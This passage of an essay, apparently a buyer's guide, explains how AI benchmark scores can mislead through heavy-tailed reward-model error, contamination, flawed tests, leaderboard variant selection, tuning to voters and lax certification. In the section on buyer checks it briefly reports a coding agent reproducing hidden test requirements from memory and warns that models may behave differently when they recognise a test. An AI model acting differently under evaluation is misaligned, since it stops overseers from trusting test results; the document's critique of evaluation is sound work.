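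With three of these six reward models, keeping the highest-scored of 32 programs gave a correct one less often than picking at random, by 8 to 17 percentage points. Independent error can't make selection worse than random, so those models' errors must have been related to whether the program worked. A fourth model did best when choosing between two programs, and its success rate was about 6 percentage points lower when choosing among 32. In this data, a buyer could have spotted the problem from r, an ordinary measure of how well each reward model ranked answers, almost as reliably as from a measure designed for the top of the score range.

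*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is much more pessimistic. It argues that a strong reversal is plausibly the default when developers optimise general-purpose AI hard enough, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation would cause it. Gui and colleagues' results support the second claim, since a test with 32 answers can't show what would happen with 10,000. Their results give little support to the first, but they come from choosing among finished answers, which is a much milder kind of optimisation than training. Choosing among ten systems is milder still. If scores were misleading only for the top 0.1% of all possible candidates, this could change the expected result of such a choice by at most 1% of the range of ability.

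### A minority with inflated scores

Even errors that aren't extreme can reverse a ranking if a few candidates have a large advantage unrelated to ability, perhaps because their developers trained them on the test questions.

Suppose 90% of candidates are honest, and their abilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 10% have a mean ability of −0.5 and the same standard deviation, but their scores are inflated by 3 points. Everyone's score also includes normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

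For a group with normal ability and normal noise, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives the standard formula:

expected ability = average ability + w × (score − average score)

where w is the variance of ability divided by the variance of ability plus that of noise. Here w = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 in both groups. The average score is 0 for honest candidates and 2.5 for inflated ones, so

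- expected ability if honest = 0.8 × score
- expected ability if inflated = −0.5 + 0.8 × (score − 2.5) = 0.8 × score − 2.5

At any given score, then, an inflated candidate is on average 2.5 points less able than an honest one. What remains is the share of inflated candidates at each score. Comparing the heights of the two bell curves gives the odds that a candidate is inflated:

odds = (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × exp(2 × score − 2.5)

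| Score | Share inflated | 0.8 × score − 2.5 × share | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.80 − 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.60 − 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 79% | 2.40 − 1.97 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 96% | 3.20 − 2.41 | 0.79 |

A candidate who scored 3 has lower expected ability than one who scored 2, or even 1. Expected ability falls as scores rise from about 1.7 to 3.0, because the share of candidates with inflated scores climbs from 20% to 80% over that range. Above 3.0, nearly all candidates have inflated scores, so expected ability rises with score again.

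The correlation between score and ability in this population is still about 0.65, and a reader could not infer a reversal from that number. Choosing the top scorer of ten is still better than choosing at random, since the top scorer has an expected ability of about 0.7, compared with −0.05 for a random pick. If all ten candidates were honest, the top scorer's expected ability would be about 1.4.

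The reversal doesn't depend on weaker candidates inflating their scores more than others, though they may have the most reason to, which would be a form of adverse selection. If candidates with inflated scores were as able as the honest ones, expected ability would still drop from 0.95 at a score of 2 to 0.47 at a score of 3. The size of the inflation matters more than who inflates. In the original example, inflation below about 2.4 points would make the ranking less reliable without reversing it, whatever the share of candidates with inflated scores.

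### Unequal noise

Some candidates have been through a longer test than others. Return to the imagined hospital, where systems succeed at 70% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points. One vendor reports 85% on a trial of 20 tasks. Another reports 78% on a trial of 500. The noise has a standard deviation of about 10 points in the short trial and 2 in the long one, so w is 0.26 for the first system and 0.90 for the second:

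- short trial: 70 + 0.26 × 15 = 73.8%
- long trial: 70 + 0.90 × 8 = 77.2%

The system with the lower score is the better bet. (This is shrinkage, applied more heavily to the noisier score.)

If half the systems on the market had the short trial and half the long one, roughly nine in ten of those scoring above 85% would also have had the short one. A buyer who didn't know which trial each system had would learn nothing from the difference between 85% and 90%, because expected success is about 76% at both scores. The noise in each trial is normally distributed, but the mixture has too many extreme values to be log-concave.

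So far, weak and strong candidates have been equally likely to get the noisy test. The damage can be much worse if noise is largest for the weakest candidates. Gui and colleagues prove that, with enough candidates, the top scorer will tend to come from whatever ability level has the noisiest scores, even if all the noise is normally distributed. This is because, at extreme scores, doubling the spread of a candidate's noise helps it more than any fixed advantage in ability. In four of the six settings they simulated, the top scorer's expected ability eventually fell as they added candidates, and in the worst setting it ended below that of a random pick. One of those four settings still had a ranking accuracy of 83%. When they made the noise largest for the strongest candidates, choosing from more candidates helped in all six settings.

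When a vendor tests a system only once, the score is less informative if the system is erratic than if it is reliable. Repeating the test is an easy way for a buyer to find out which kind they have.

### When the score and the criterion really conflict

In all of these examples, ability helps a candidate score well. Sometimes what raises the score also lowers performance on the buyer's task, and then r can be negative.

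The clearest evidence comes from older research on image classifiers. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) compared accuracy on data resembling a model's training data with accuracy on unfamiliar data. Earlier studies had usually found that the two rise together, as they did for ImageNet and its replacement test set, and one large study had reported no trade-offs.

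Teney and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from the Camelyon17 dataset, then tested them on familiar images and on unfamiliar ones from a different hospital. They took ten versions of one network, which differed only in their random starting points, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every version, more training came with slightly better accuracy on the familiar images and worse accuracy on the unfamiliar ones. The pattern was much clearer when they also trained thousands of models to rely on different features of the images. Accuracy on both kinds of images rose together up to a point, after which one rose as the other fell. Inverse correlations also appeared, to some extent, in four of five other datasets.

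This happens because a model can rely on a feature that works only in familiar surroundings. If one class of object usually appears on grass in the training photographs, a model that uses grass to identify that class will score well on similar photographs but badly on ones where a different class appears on grass. Models that rely more on this shortcut score higher on familiar photographs and do worse elsewhere.

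Teney and colleagues also explain why others could have missed the inverse pattern. It disappeared when they kept only the models with ten passes of training and plotted all ten versions together. Accuracy on familiar data was then almost the same for every model, while accuracy on unfamiliar data varied widely.

This evidence matters most to an organisation that trains a model on its own data and has to choose which version to keep, because the experiments mostly compared versions of the same small classifier. Across very different models the usual correlation is still positive, so the evidence doesn't give a buyer reason to distrust the leading language model. A hospital group that picks the version with the best results at one site, then installs it at ten others, could be choosing the one that depends most on that site's scanners. If r is as low as −0.2, the best scorer of ten versions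 is on average 0.31 standard deviations worse than the average version. The group could avoid this mistake by testing each version on data from a site that wasn't used to train it.

### The surgeon who doesn't look the part

The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb recommends choosing a heart surgeon who looks like a butcher over one who looks like a surgeon. In the version published by the menswear retailer Mr Porter, he makes this choice "conditional on having made a successful career in his profession". That condition is essential because a surgeon who succeeded without looking the part must have had something else to offer.

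In this argument, looks may be unrelated to skill among people in general, rather than an inflated or noisy measure of it, and still become a negative signal among those who have passed a filter. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. In 1946, Joseph Berkson of the Mayo Clinic warned that two unrelated diseases can appear negatively related among hospital patients, because either one can be the reason a patient is there.

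Suppose skill and polish are independent among applicants to surgery, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the profession admits the top 10% on their sum. Among those admitted, skill and polish correlate at about −0.71. A surgeon of average polish needed a lot of skill to get in, and has an expected skill of 2.2. A surgeon whose polish is two standard deviations above average didn't need much, and has an expected skill of 0.7.

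Selecting people by their total score can make two abilities negatively correlated within the selected group, even when they are positively correlated overall. Downey (2022), in *Jumping to Conclusions*, uses the verbal and mathematical scores of about 1,400 young Americans who took the SAT. The two scores have an overall correlation of 0.73. Among people with a total of at least 1320, as at an imaginary elite university, the correlation is −0.33. Among those between 1200 and 1300, whom a second-tier college might admit and keep, it is −0.84. A college that required only 700 would still have a correlation of 0.69, so a filter that weak doesn't reverse the relationship.

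Taleb's advice is therefore sound if the two surgeons have equal professional standing and polish helps surgeons gain standing. If standing is the sum of skill and polish, the less polished of two surgeons with the same standing must be more skilled. The same reasoning could apply to two AI systems tied on a leaderboard. If voters reward both correct answers and attractive prose, the system with the plainer prose is probably correct more often.

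The argument fails if the filter ignored polish, as a purely technical exam would, or if the candidates are newcomers who haven't yet passed any filter. It can also fail if the polished surgeon has the better record, because that lead can outweigh the difference in polish. If the records measure skill directly, such as by patients' survival adjusted for how ill they were, then equal and precise records mean equal skill, and appearance is no further evidence of it. Polish may also be part of the criterion, since a doctor who has to explain a frightening choice to patients needs some of it.

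The essay *Misidentifying talent* describes how baseball scouts wrote about players' faces and builds, and how nearly every team ignored Joe Morgan, later one of the game's great players, because he was short. A new team signed him after hiring Bill Wight, a scout whom others mocked for choosing funny-looking players. These stories show that scouts filtered players by looks and that teams missed good players as a result. They are weaker evidence that short professionals were better than tall ones on average, because they are about players who turned out to be great.

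### Signs of a reversal

- Heavy-tailed error: one candidate is far ahead of the rest, and most of the lead disappears on a second test. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting, on a logarithmic scale, the share of known bad answers that score above each level. A curve that flattens out at high scores indicates a heavy tail.
- Inflated minority: the scores form a second cluster near the top, or a few high scorers fall sharply on new questions while the others hold steady.
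- Unequal noise: candidates with short tests or few ratings take most of the top places. If the noise is unrelated to ability, they take most of the bottom places too.
- Real trade-off: as developers tune a system, its score on familiar data keeps rising while its score on data from elsewhere falls.
- Earlier filter: every candidate has passed the same selection, and two qualities that both helped them pass are negatively related among those who remain.

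## Scores that candidates can inflate

A developer can raise a system's score without making the system better at the buyer's work, and often without cheating. The training data may include the benchmark's questions, or many tasks of the same type. The developer may test dozens of versions and publish only the best score, tune the answers to the tastes of the people who vote on them, or run the test with unusually favorable tools and settings.

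How much this harms a buyer's choice depends mainly on how unevenly the candidates do it. Suppose the systems on the market differ in ability with a standard deviation of 6 points on some benchmark, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3. If inflation is unrelated to ability and to noise, then

r = ability SD ÷ √(ability SD² + noise SD² + inflation SD²)

where SD is the standard deviation across systems. Equal inflation leaves the ranking alone: if every developer adds exactly 10 points, the inflation SD is zero and r stays at 6 ÷ √45, or 0.89. If the average is still 10 points but the amount varies with a standard deviation of 6, r falls to 6 ÷ √81, or 0.67, and the chance that the higher scorer of two is better drops from 85% to 73%. The damage is worse still when a few candidates inflate heavily and the rest don't, since a higher score can then predict lower ability, as in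 the earlier example of an inflated minority.

### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, can differ greatly between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few examples from a benchmark and checked whether it wrote out others that were not in its input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, along with their solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, ERNIE reproduced 85% and DeepSeek 0%.

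These percentages don't measure how much scores are inflated, because a model that remembers a solution might have solved the problem anyway. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites an estimate closer to what a buyer needs, from Riddell, Ni and Cohan. On HumanEval and a similar benchmark, they found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most similar to their training data and on those least similar. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, since problems that are common online are probably easier than unusual ones.

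Developers can't fully prevent inflated scores by deleting exact copies of the benchmark questions from training data. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that a model can also be led to the right answer by paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and text that another model wrote after seeing the benchmark.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

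In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark used in METR's study of maintainers. Software engineers had chosen its 500 problems from 1,699. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: flawed tests and contamination.

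OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. A model that solved every problem except the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

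To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem in the set. Each could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description left out, and the software version that had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months.

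The two faults make each other worse. If no model had memorized the original fix, a test that requires a function name the task doesn't state would lower every model's score by about the same amount, which wouldn't distort the ranking. But a model that has memorized the fix can pass the test and gain an advantage over the others.

OpenAI had good reason to stop using the benchmark to measure progress. It's less clear that the benchmark misranked the leading models, because the audit found contamination in all three companies' models and didn't estimate how many points each gained from it.

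OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder cases of contamination there. According to Ganhotra, the recommendation lasted five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

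In the eight months before that, the best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that top score must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, but the reviewers estimated that these make up only 4% to 9% of the benchmark. Models might have passed others through lucky guesses or memory. Much of the rise could still be real progress, but the audit can't show how much.

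### Practice on the benchmark's type of task

A developer can keep every benchmark question out of the training data and still include thousands of similar ones. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task, which Hardt likens to cramming for an exam. They don't consider it malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons.

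In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried Hardt's remedy on 61 models and 24 benchmarks by giving every model the same practice. They first tested each model as it was. Then, for each benchmark, they fine-tuned the original model (trained it further) on the practice questions and tested it on the separate test questions.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. It is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the practice to 0.76 after it, which means that two benchmarks on average put 76% of pairs of models in the same order before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The benchmarks whose rankings had been most erratic changed the most. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions,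 had an average tau of 0.23 with the other benchmarks before the practice and 0.74 after it.

For base models, the agreement between rankings after identical training seems to reflect differences that already existed, rather than the training making the models behave alike. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models, before any fine-tuning, predicted text from 2025 that was too recent to be in their training data. The resulting rankings had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For models already trained to follow instructions, the figure was only 0.51.

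After the practice, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, and it rose with the amount of computing used in training. However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the agreement would probably be lower among a few large models of similar size, because their abilities would vary less. The method also requires permission to fine-tune the models, which some commercial vendors don't readily give, and practice questions, which many newer benchmarks lack. It equalises only practice, so a model that has memorised the test answers keeps that advantage.

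*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* presents a method that needs no practice set. The model first trains on one question with a known answer to learn the format. It then answers each benchmark question many times without seeing the correct answer, and the training rewards it for matching its own most common answer. Models did almost as well on a held-out half of the questions as on the half used for training, which suggests that the method doesn't just fit the model to the test.

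The method also gives steadier results. On one set of mathematical problems, changing the single example moved the score by less than a point, whereas changing the data for ordinary fine-tuning moved it by more than 16. The researchers then used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. Those versions had led by 27 points on average, but nearly all of that lead disappeared once every model had the same preparation. A few kept an advantage, including one that had learned from a stronger model's answers. A buyer who planned to fine-tune anyway might have lost little by choosing the original model.

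### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. A 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between the two.

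Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the score they liked best. In early 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for images, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

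Choosing the best score inflates it even if the variants are equally good, because the chosen variant is probably also the luckiest. For n equally good variants with normal noise, the expected inflation is the standard error of a score times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which also appears in the formula for selection gain. For ten variants, that is 1.54 standard errors.

To see how large the effect can be, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models scored between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11.

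| Variants tested | Expected inflation (standard errors) | Expected inflation (points, if the standard error is 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A 22-point bonus means winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%. That is a small difference in quality, but it is enough to move a model several places. If two companies have equally good models, and one publishes the best of ten scores while the other publishes its only score, the first company will rank higher 10 times in 11.

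LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two copies' scores were within each other's margin of error, which is true, but a company that submits many variants exploits exactly this ordinary error. LMArena also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone, and that Cohere had itself tested nine such models in 2025.

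LMArena's account of the size of the effect is better supported. Singh and colleagues report a simulated boost of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Ten equally good variants would produce a 100-point boost only if the standard error were about 65 points, six times what their own experiment implies. LMArena's simulation gave a boost of 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which fits the table, since more votes mean a smaller standard error. The boost also shrinks as new votes come in after release, and pooling old and new votes halves it once there are equal numbers of each.

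*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, adds that some of the gain may be real, because variants differ and a benchmark is partly meant to find the best one. If the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is again 11, the winner will score about 23 points above the average variant. About 10 of those points are real and 13 are luck.

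Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 rules, Arena marks a score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release, requires early-access models to be identical to the versions later released, and keeps a public list of retired models. But companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of perhaps three variants at a time, but Arena has adopted neither. A buyer should therefore give little weight to a small lead while the score is preliminary.

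### Tuning to voters' tastes

New votes correct for luck, but not for a variant that is better only at winning votes. In April 2025 Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick by citing its second place on the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model in second place was an "experimental" version that gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please voters. The downloadable version came 32nd. Scores were close together, so the thirty-place gap exaggerates the difference in quality, but anyone who chose Maverick for its rank got a different model from the one that earned it.

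LMArena already had a partial correction, under which the experimental version dropped to fifth. Its statistical model estimates how many votes an answer wins through its length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and LMArena subtracts that advantage from the scores. The correction can't remove the effect of a quality that nobody has counted, such as flattery. It may also remove the effect of something a buyer wants, if the buyer's own users prefer longer answers.

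Singh and colleagues also tested what a company can gain by training on data from the leaderboard. When they raised the share of this data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't directly measure human votes. That seems a fair limit on the claim, but companies with more of this data than their competitors could still tune their models in the same way.

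### Tools and settings

Changing the tools or marking rules can also move a score, as in the earlier examples of Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.1. When the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting one more way of phrasing a multiple-choice answer, Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43 on the company's combined index, while Maverick rose from 49 to 50. The change was a correction, but it narrowed the gap between the two models by six points. Someone who can choose the rules after seeing the results can shift scores this way on purpose.

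Even the order of the answer choices can affect rankings. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) shuffled the choices on a multiple-choice benchmark and got a Kendall's tau of only 0.56 between the old and new rankings, which means that roughly one pair of models in five changed places. The models in that study are old, but testers still change their methods. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to its testing software in February 2026, and scores from before and after such a change can't be safely compared. Entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* sometimes name the tools used, and one GPT-5.5 listing specifies OpenAI's Codex software. A buyer without access to that software will probably get a different result.

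### Checks a buyer can make

Fresh questions are the most direct check for inflated scores. Some benchmarks add them regularly. LiveBench does so every month, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). Programs can also write new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that three leading models could guess a missing part of a question much less often when the questions were newly generated by a system called FLAME than when they came from existing benchmarks. Private tasks from the buyer's own work are an even better check.

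As with an inflated minority, the warning sign is one candidate's score dropping much further than the rest. The new question set needs to be fairly large to show this. At 70% accuracy, a score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so a five-point difference between two candidates' drops could easily be chance. Fresh questions can't detect everything, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that this could weaken the link between test results and behaviour in use.

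Rewording existing questions takes less work, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Position* (2025), natural rewording changed the scores of seven small models by 10 to 50 points, sometimes upwards, so a fall after rewording doesn't prove that a model had memorised anything. Song and colleagues deliberately damaged the questions. Several copies of a model each deleted parts of a question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and another copy answered from the combined result. Many models did better this way than when the question was passed on intact. Song and colleagues attribute this to scattered clues triggering recall of the original, but the test used 100 questions and several attempts at restating each one, so there could be other explanations.

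A more telling test is to change a question so that the correct answer changes too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a coding agent that stated hidden test requirements in 23% of its attempts, though nobody had given them to it. The agent kept following those requirements after the researchers changed the task to contradict them, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized them.

A buyer who can't run tests can use dates to look for inflated scores. Models whose training ended before a benchmark appeared can't have seen its questions, so *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compares models by when their training data ends. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a second benchmark to check whether scores on the first became inflated after its release. If newer models score much higher than older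 ones on an old public benchmark but not on a recent one that tests the same skill, inflation is a likely reason. A steep rise on one benchmark is weak evidence of inflation, because models' abilities have also improved quickly.

Finally, a buyer can ask for an audit record. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should have one, and that it should include what reviewers found and removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, the steps taken against leaks, the remaining uncertainty and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI's two audits fall short of this standard because the company published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. Arena does better in some respects, since it publishes its past rankings and its changelog records corrections, such as one in May 2026 for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left.

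Ganhotra wants the same record for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, against 68.5% for its predecessor, but gave no results for competitors and did not describe the tasks. A buyer can also ask the vendor how many variants it tested, which tools it used and whether the version it tested is the one on sale.

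## Certificates, professional exams and vendor reputation

A buyer who can't test a system and doesn't trust the published scores may look for a certificate from someone who has checked it. How much the certificate helps depends on what the certifier checked and which vendors chose to apply. In one well-documented case, companies with a certificate were less trustworthy on average than those without.

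### What a certificate can attest

Some certificates cover a process. For example, an auditor confirms that a company has written procedures for managing AI risks and follows them, without measuring ability. A professional licence, by contrast, means that the holder has met a minimum standard. A security test covers one version of a product on a given day, and the result may be out of date after the next update.

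A buyer can judge most certificates by asking what the certifier checked, how many applicants fail, who pays for the check and whether the certifier ever withdraws the certificate.

A certificate's value to a buyer depends on how many vendors fail the exam, because the buyer sees only who passed and not their scores. Suppose every vendor takes an exam that correlates with the criterion at 0.5, and the buyer picks at random from those who pass. If exam scores and the criterion are jointly normal, the chosen vendor's expected result on the criterion is 0.88 standard deviations above the average for all vendors when 10% pass, 0.40 when half pass and 0.10 when 90% pass. When nearly every vendor passes, the certificate mainly helps buyers avoid the few that failed.

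That calculation assumes that everyone takes the exam. When vendors can choose whether to apply, the gain can be negative.

### How weaker vendors come to hold the seal

A vendor that buyers already trust gains little from a seal, while one they have reason to doubt may gain a lot and is therefore more likely to apply. Most of these applicants fail if the check is strict. If it is lax, they pass, and through adverse selection the vendors with the seal end up worse than those without it.

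Suppose that 900 of 1,000 vendors are sound and 100 are unreliable. A fifth of the sound vendors apply for a seal and all of those applicants pass, while 60% of the unreliable vendors apply.

| Unreliable applicants that the check fails | Unreliable share of seal holders | Unreliable share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| Half | 14% | 9% |
| Two thirds | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 3% | 12% |

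A check that catches half the unreliable applicants sounds useful, but here a buyer would still do better to avoid the seal. The seal is good news only if

sound vendors' application rate × pass rate > unreliable vendors' application rate × pass rate

The certifier controls the pass rates but not which vendors apply. The more eager unreliable vendors are to apply, the stricter the check must be just to keep the seal from being evidence of unreliability.

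### The TRUSTe study

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed on their registration and payment pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with the seal were safer. Edelman looked up ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the most popular websites, according to a large American internet provider. SiteAdvisor's programs entered a new email address in every sign-up form they found and counted the resulting messages. They also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

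| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, although about 95% of sites with the seal were trustworthy. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

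He also considered a less damning explanation, site complexity, which seems to account for part of the gap. TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, and a site with downloads and sign-up forms has more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than a page of plain text. When he compared only sites with downloads or forms, the association was about half as strong as in the raw comparison but still statistically significant.

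TRUSTe's membership also seems to have got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (The 5.4% covers only members that were among the popular sites.) Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he assumed each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. The trend fits his explanation of why buyers keep trusting a poor seal. Reputable companies join first, some buyers are slow to notice that the membership has changed, and dubious companies profit in the meantime.

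Edelman disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, the for-profit company whose ratings he treated as correct. SiteAdvisor's tests were largely automated, which would have made it hard to single out TRUSTe's members. Still, his tie to the company is a reason to check the result with another source of ratings.

Edelman posted an earlier version of the study in 2006, and TRUSTe replied to it. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* (Edelman, 2006) reports the company's reply that two of the four offenders he had named no longer held certificates, that it had listed a third by mistake, and that further tests would check the fourth. TRUSTe also argued that his conclusions reflected SiteAdvisor's peculiarities. Edelman answered that the two former members had held their certificates for at least 13 months and at least eight months, and that their practices had been bad all along.

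The objection about SiteAdvisor is partly right. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what its downloads could contain, so a site could obey every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study shows that the seal was a bad guide to spam and spyware, which most visitors probably cared about more than the wording of a privacy policy, but it doesn't show that TRUSTe misapplied its rules.

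### Strict checks and missed reviews

BBBOnLine, a rival seal, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. Three of BBBOnLine's 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites. Chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time, so the low count is weaker evidence than it looks. The data does show fairly clearly that BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's problem.

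Both organisations charged the sites they certified, TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnLine up to $7,000. Edelman points out that a certifier has a reason to be lenient when candidates pay it, but that can't fully explain the difference between these two. BBBOnLine's stricter checks were also slow. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

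TRUSTe rarely withdrew a certificate. Edelman cites a report that the company revoked two in its first ten years. It had received 3,416 user complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which had told the public that it recertified members every year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The company agreed to pay $200,000 and stop misrepresenting its process but did not admit wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March.

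TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said that the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total. *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy seal programme* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2014) reports his explanation that most of the clients concerned had two-year contracts and were reviewed at renewal. The case shows that a buyer can't assume a promised annual review will happen, though it doesn't show whether members were less trustworthy than other sites.

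### A badge that buyers had reason to trust

The better evidence for certification comes from eBay's British site, which introduced a "top rated seller" badge in 2009. To qualify, a seller needed at least 100 transactions or £2,000 of sales in the previous year, at least 98% positive feedback and very few low ratings. eBay checked every month and removed the badge from sellers who fell short. It charged nothing for the badge and gave badge holders discounts on its fees, so it had no certification income to lose by refusing a seller.

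Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2013), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, measured the badge's value to sellers using 16.6 million listings in which the same seller offered the same item more than once, sometimes with the badge and sometimes without. This removes most of the differences between good and bad sellers that would otherwise distort the comparison. The badge raised the chance of a sale by 7%, or about two extra sales per hundred listings. Buyers would pay roughly 94p more for a typical £14 item.

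The badge's effect was 11% in product categories where few listings carried it and 4% where many did. Elfenbein and colleagues suggest that fewer sellers qualify in risky categories, so buyers learn more from a badge there. The effect was also larger for sellers with short records (8%) than for those with long ones (5%), though even the sellers with short records had passed the sales threshold.

The study measured how buyers responded, and buyers can respond to a worthless seal too. Some websites believed that the TRUSTe seal increased their registrations. The racehorse market, which Elfenbein and colleagues also mention, provides better evidence about quality itself. Wimmer and Chezum found that certified racehorses sold for more than uncertified ones and later had better racing careers.

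The eBay result also conflicts less with Edelman's than it seems to. If a badge is worth most to sellers with little reputation, those sellers have the most reason to want one, which is how adverse selection begins. eBay was well protected against this because it could see how past sales had gone, including individual low ratings that buyers couldn't see.

### Certificates for companies that make or use AI

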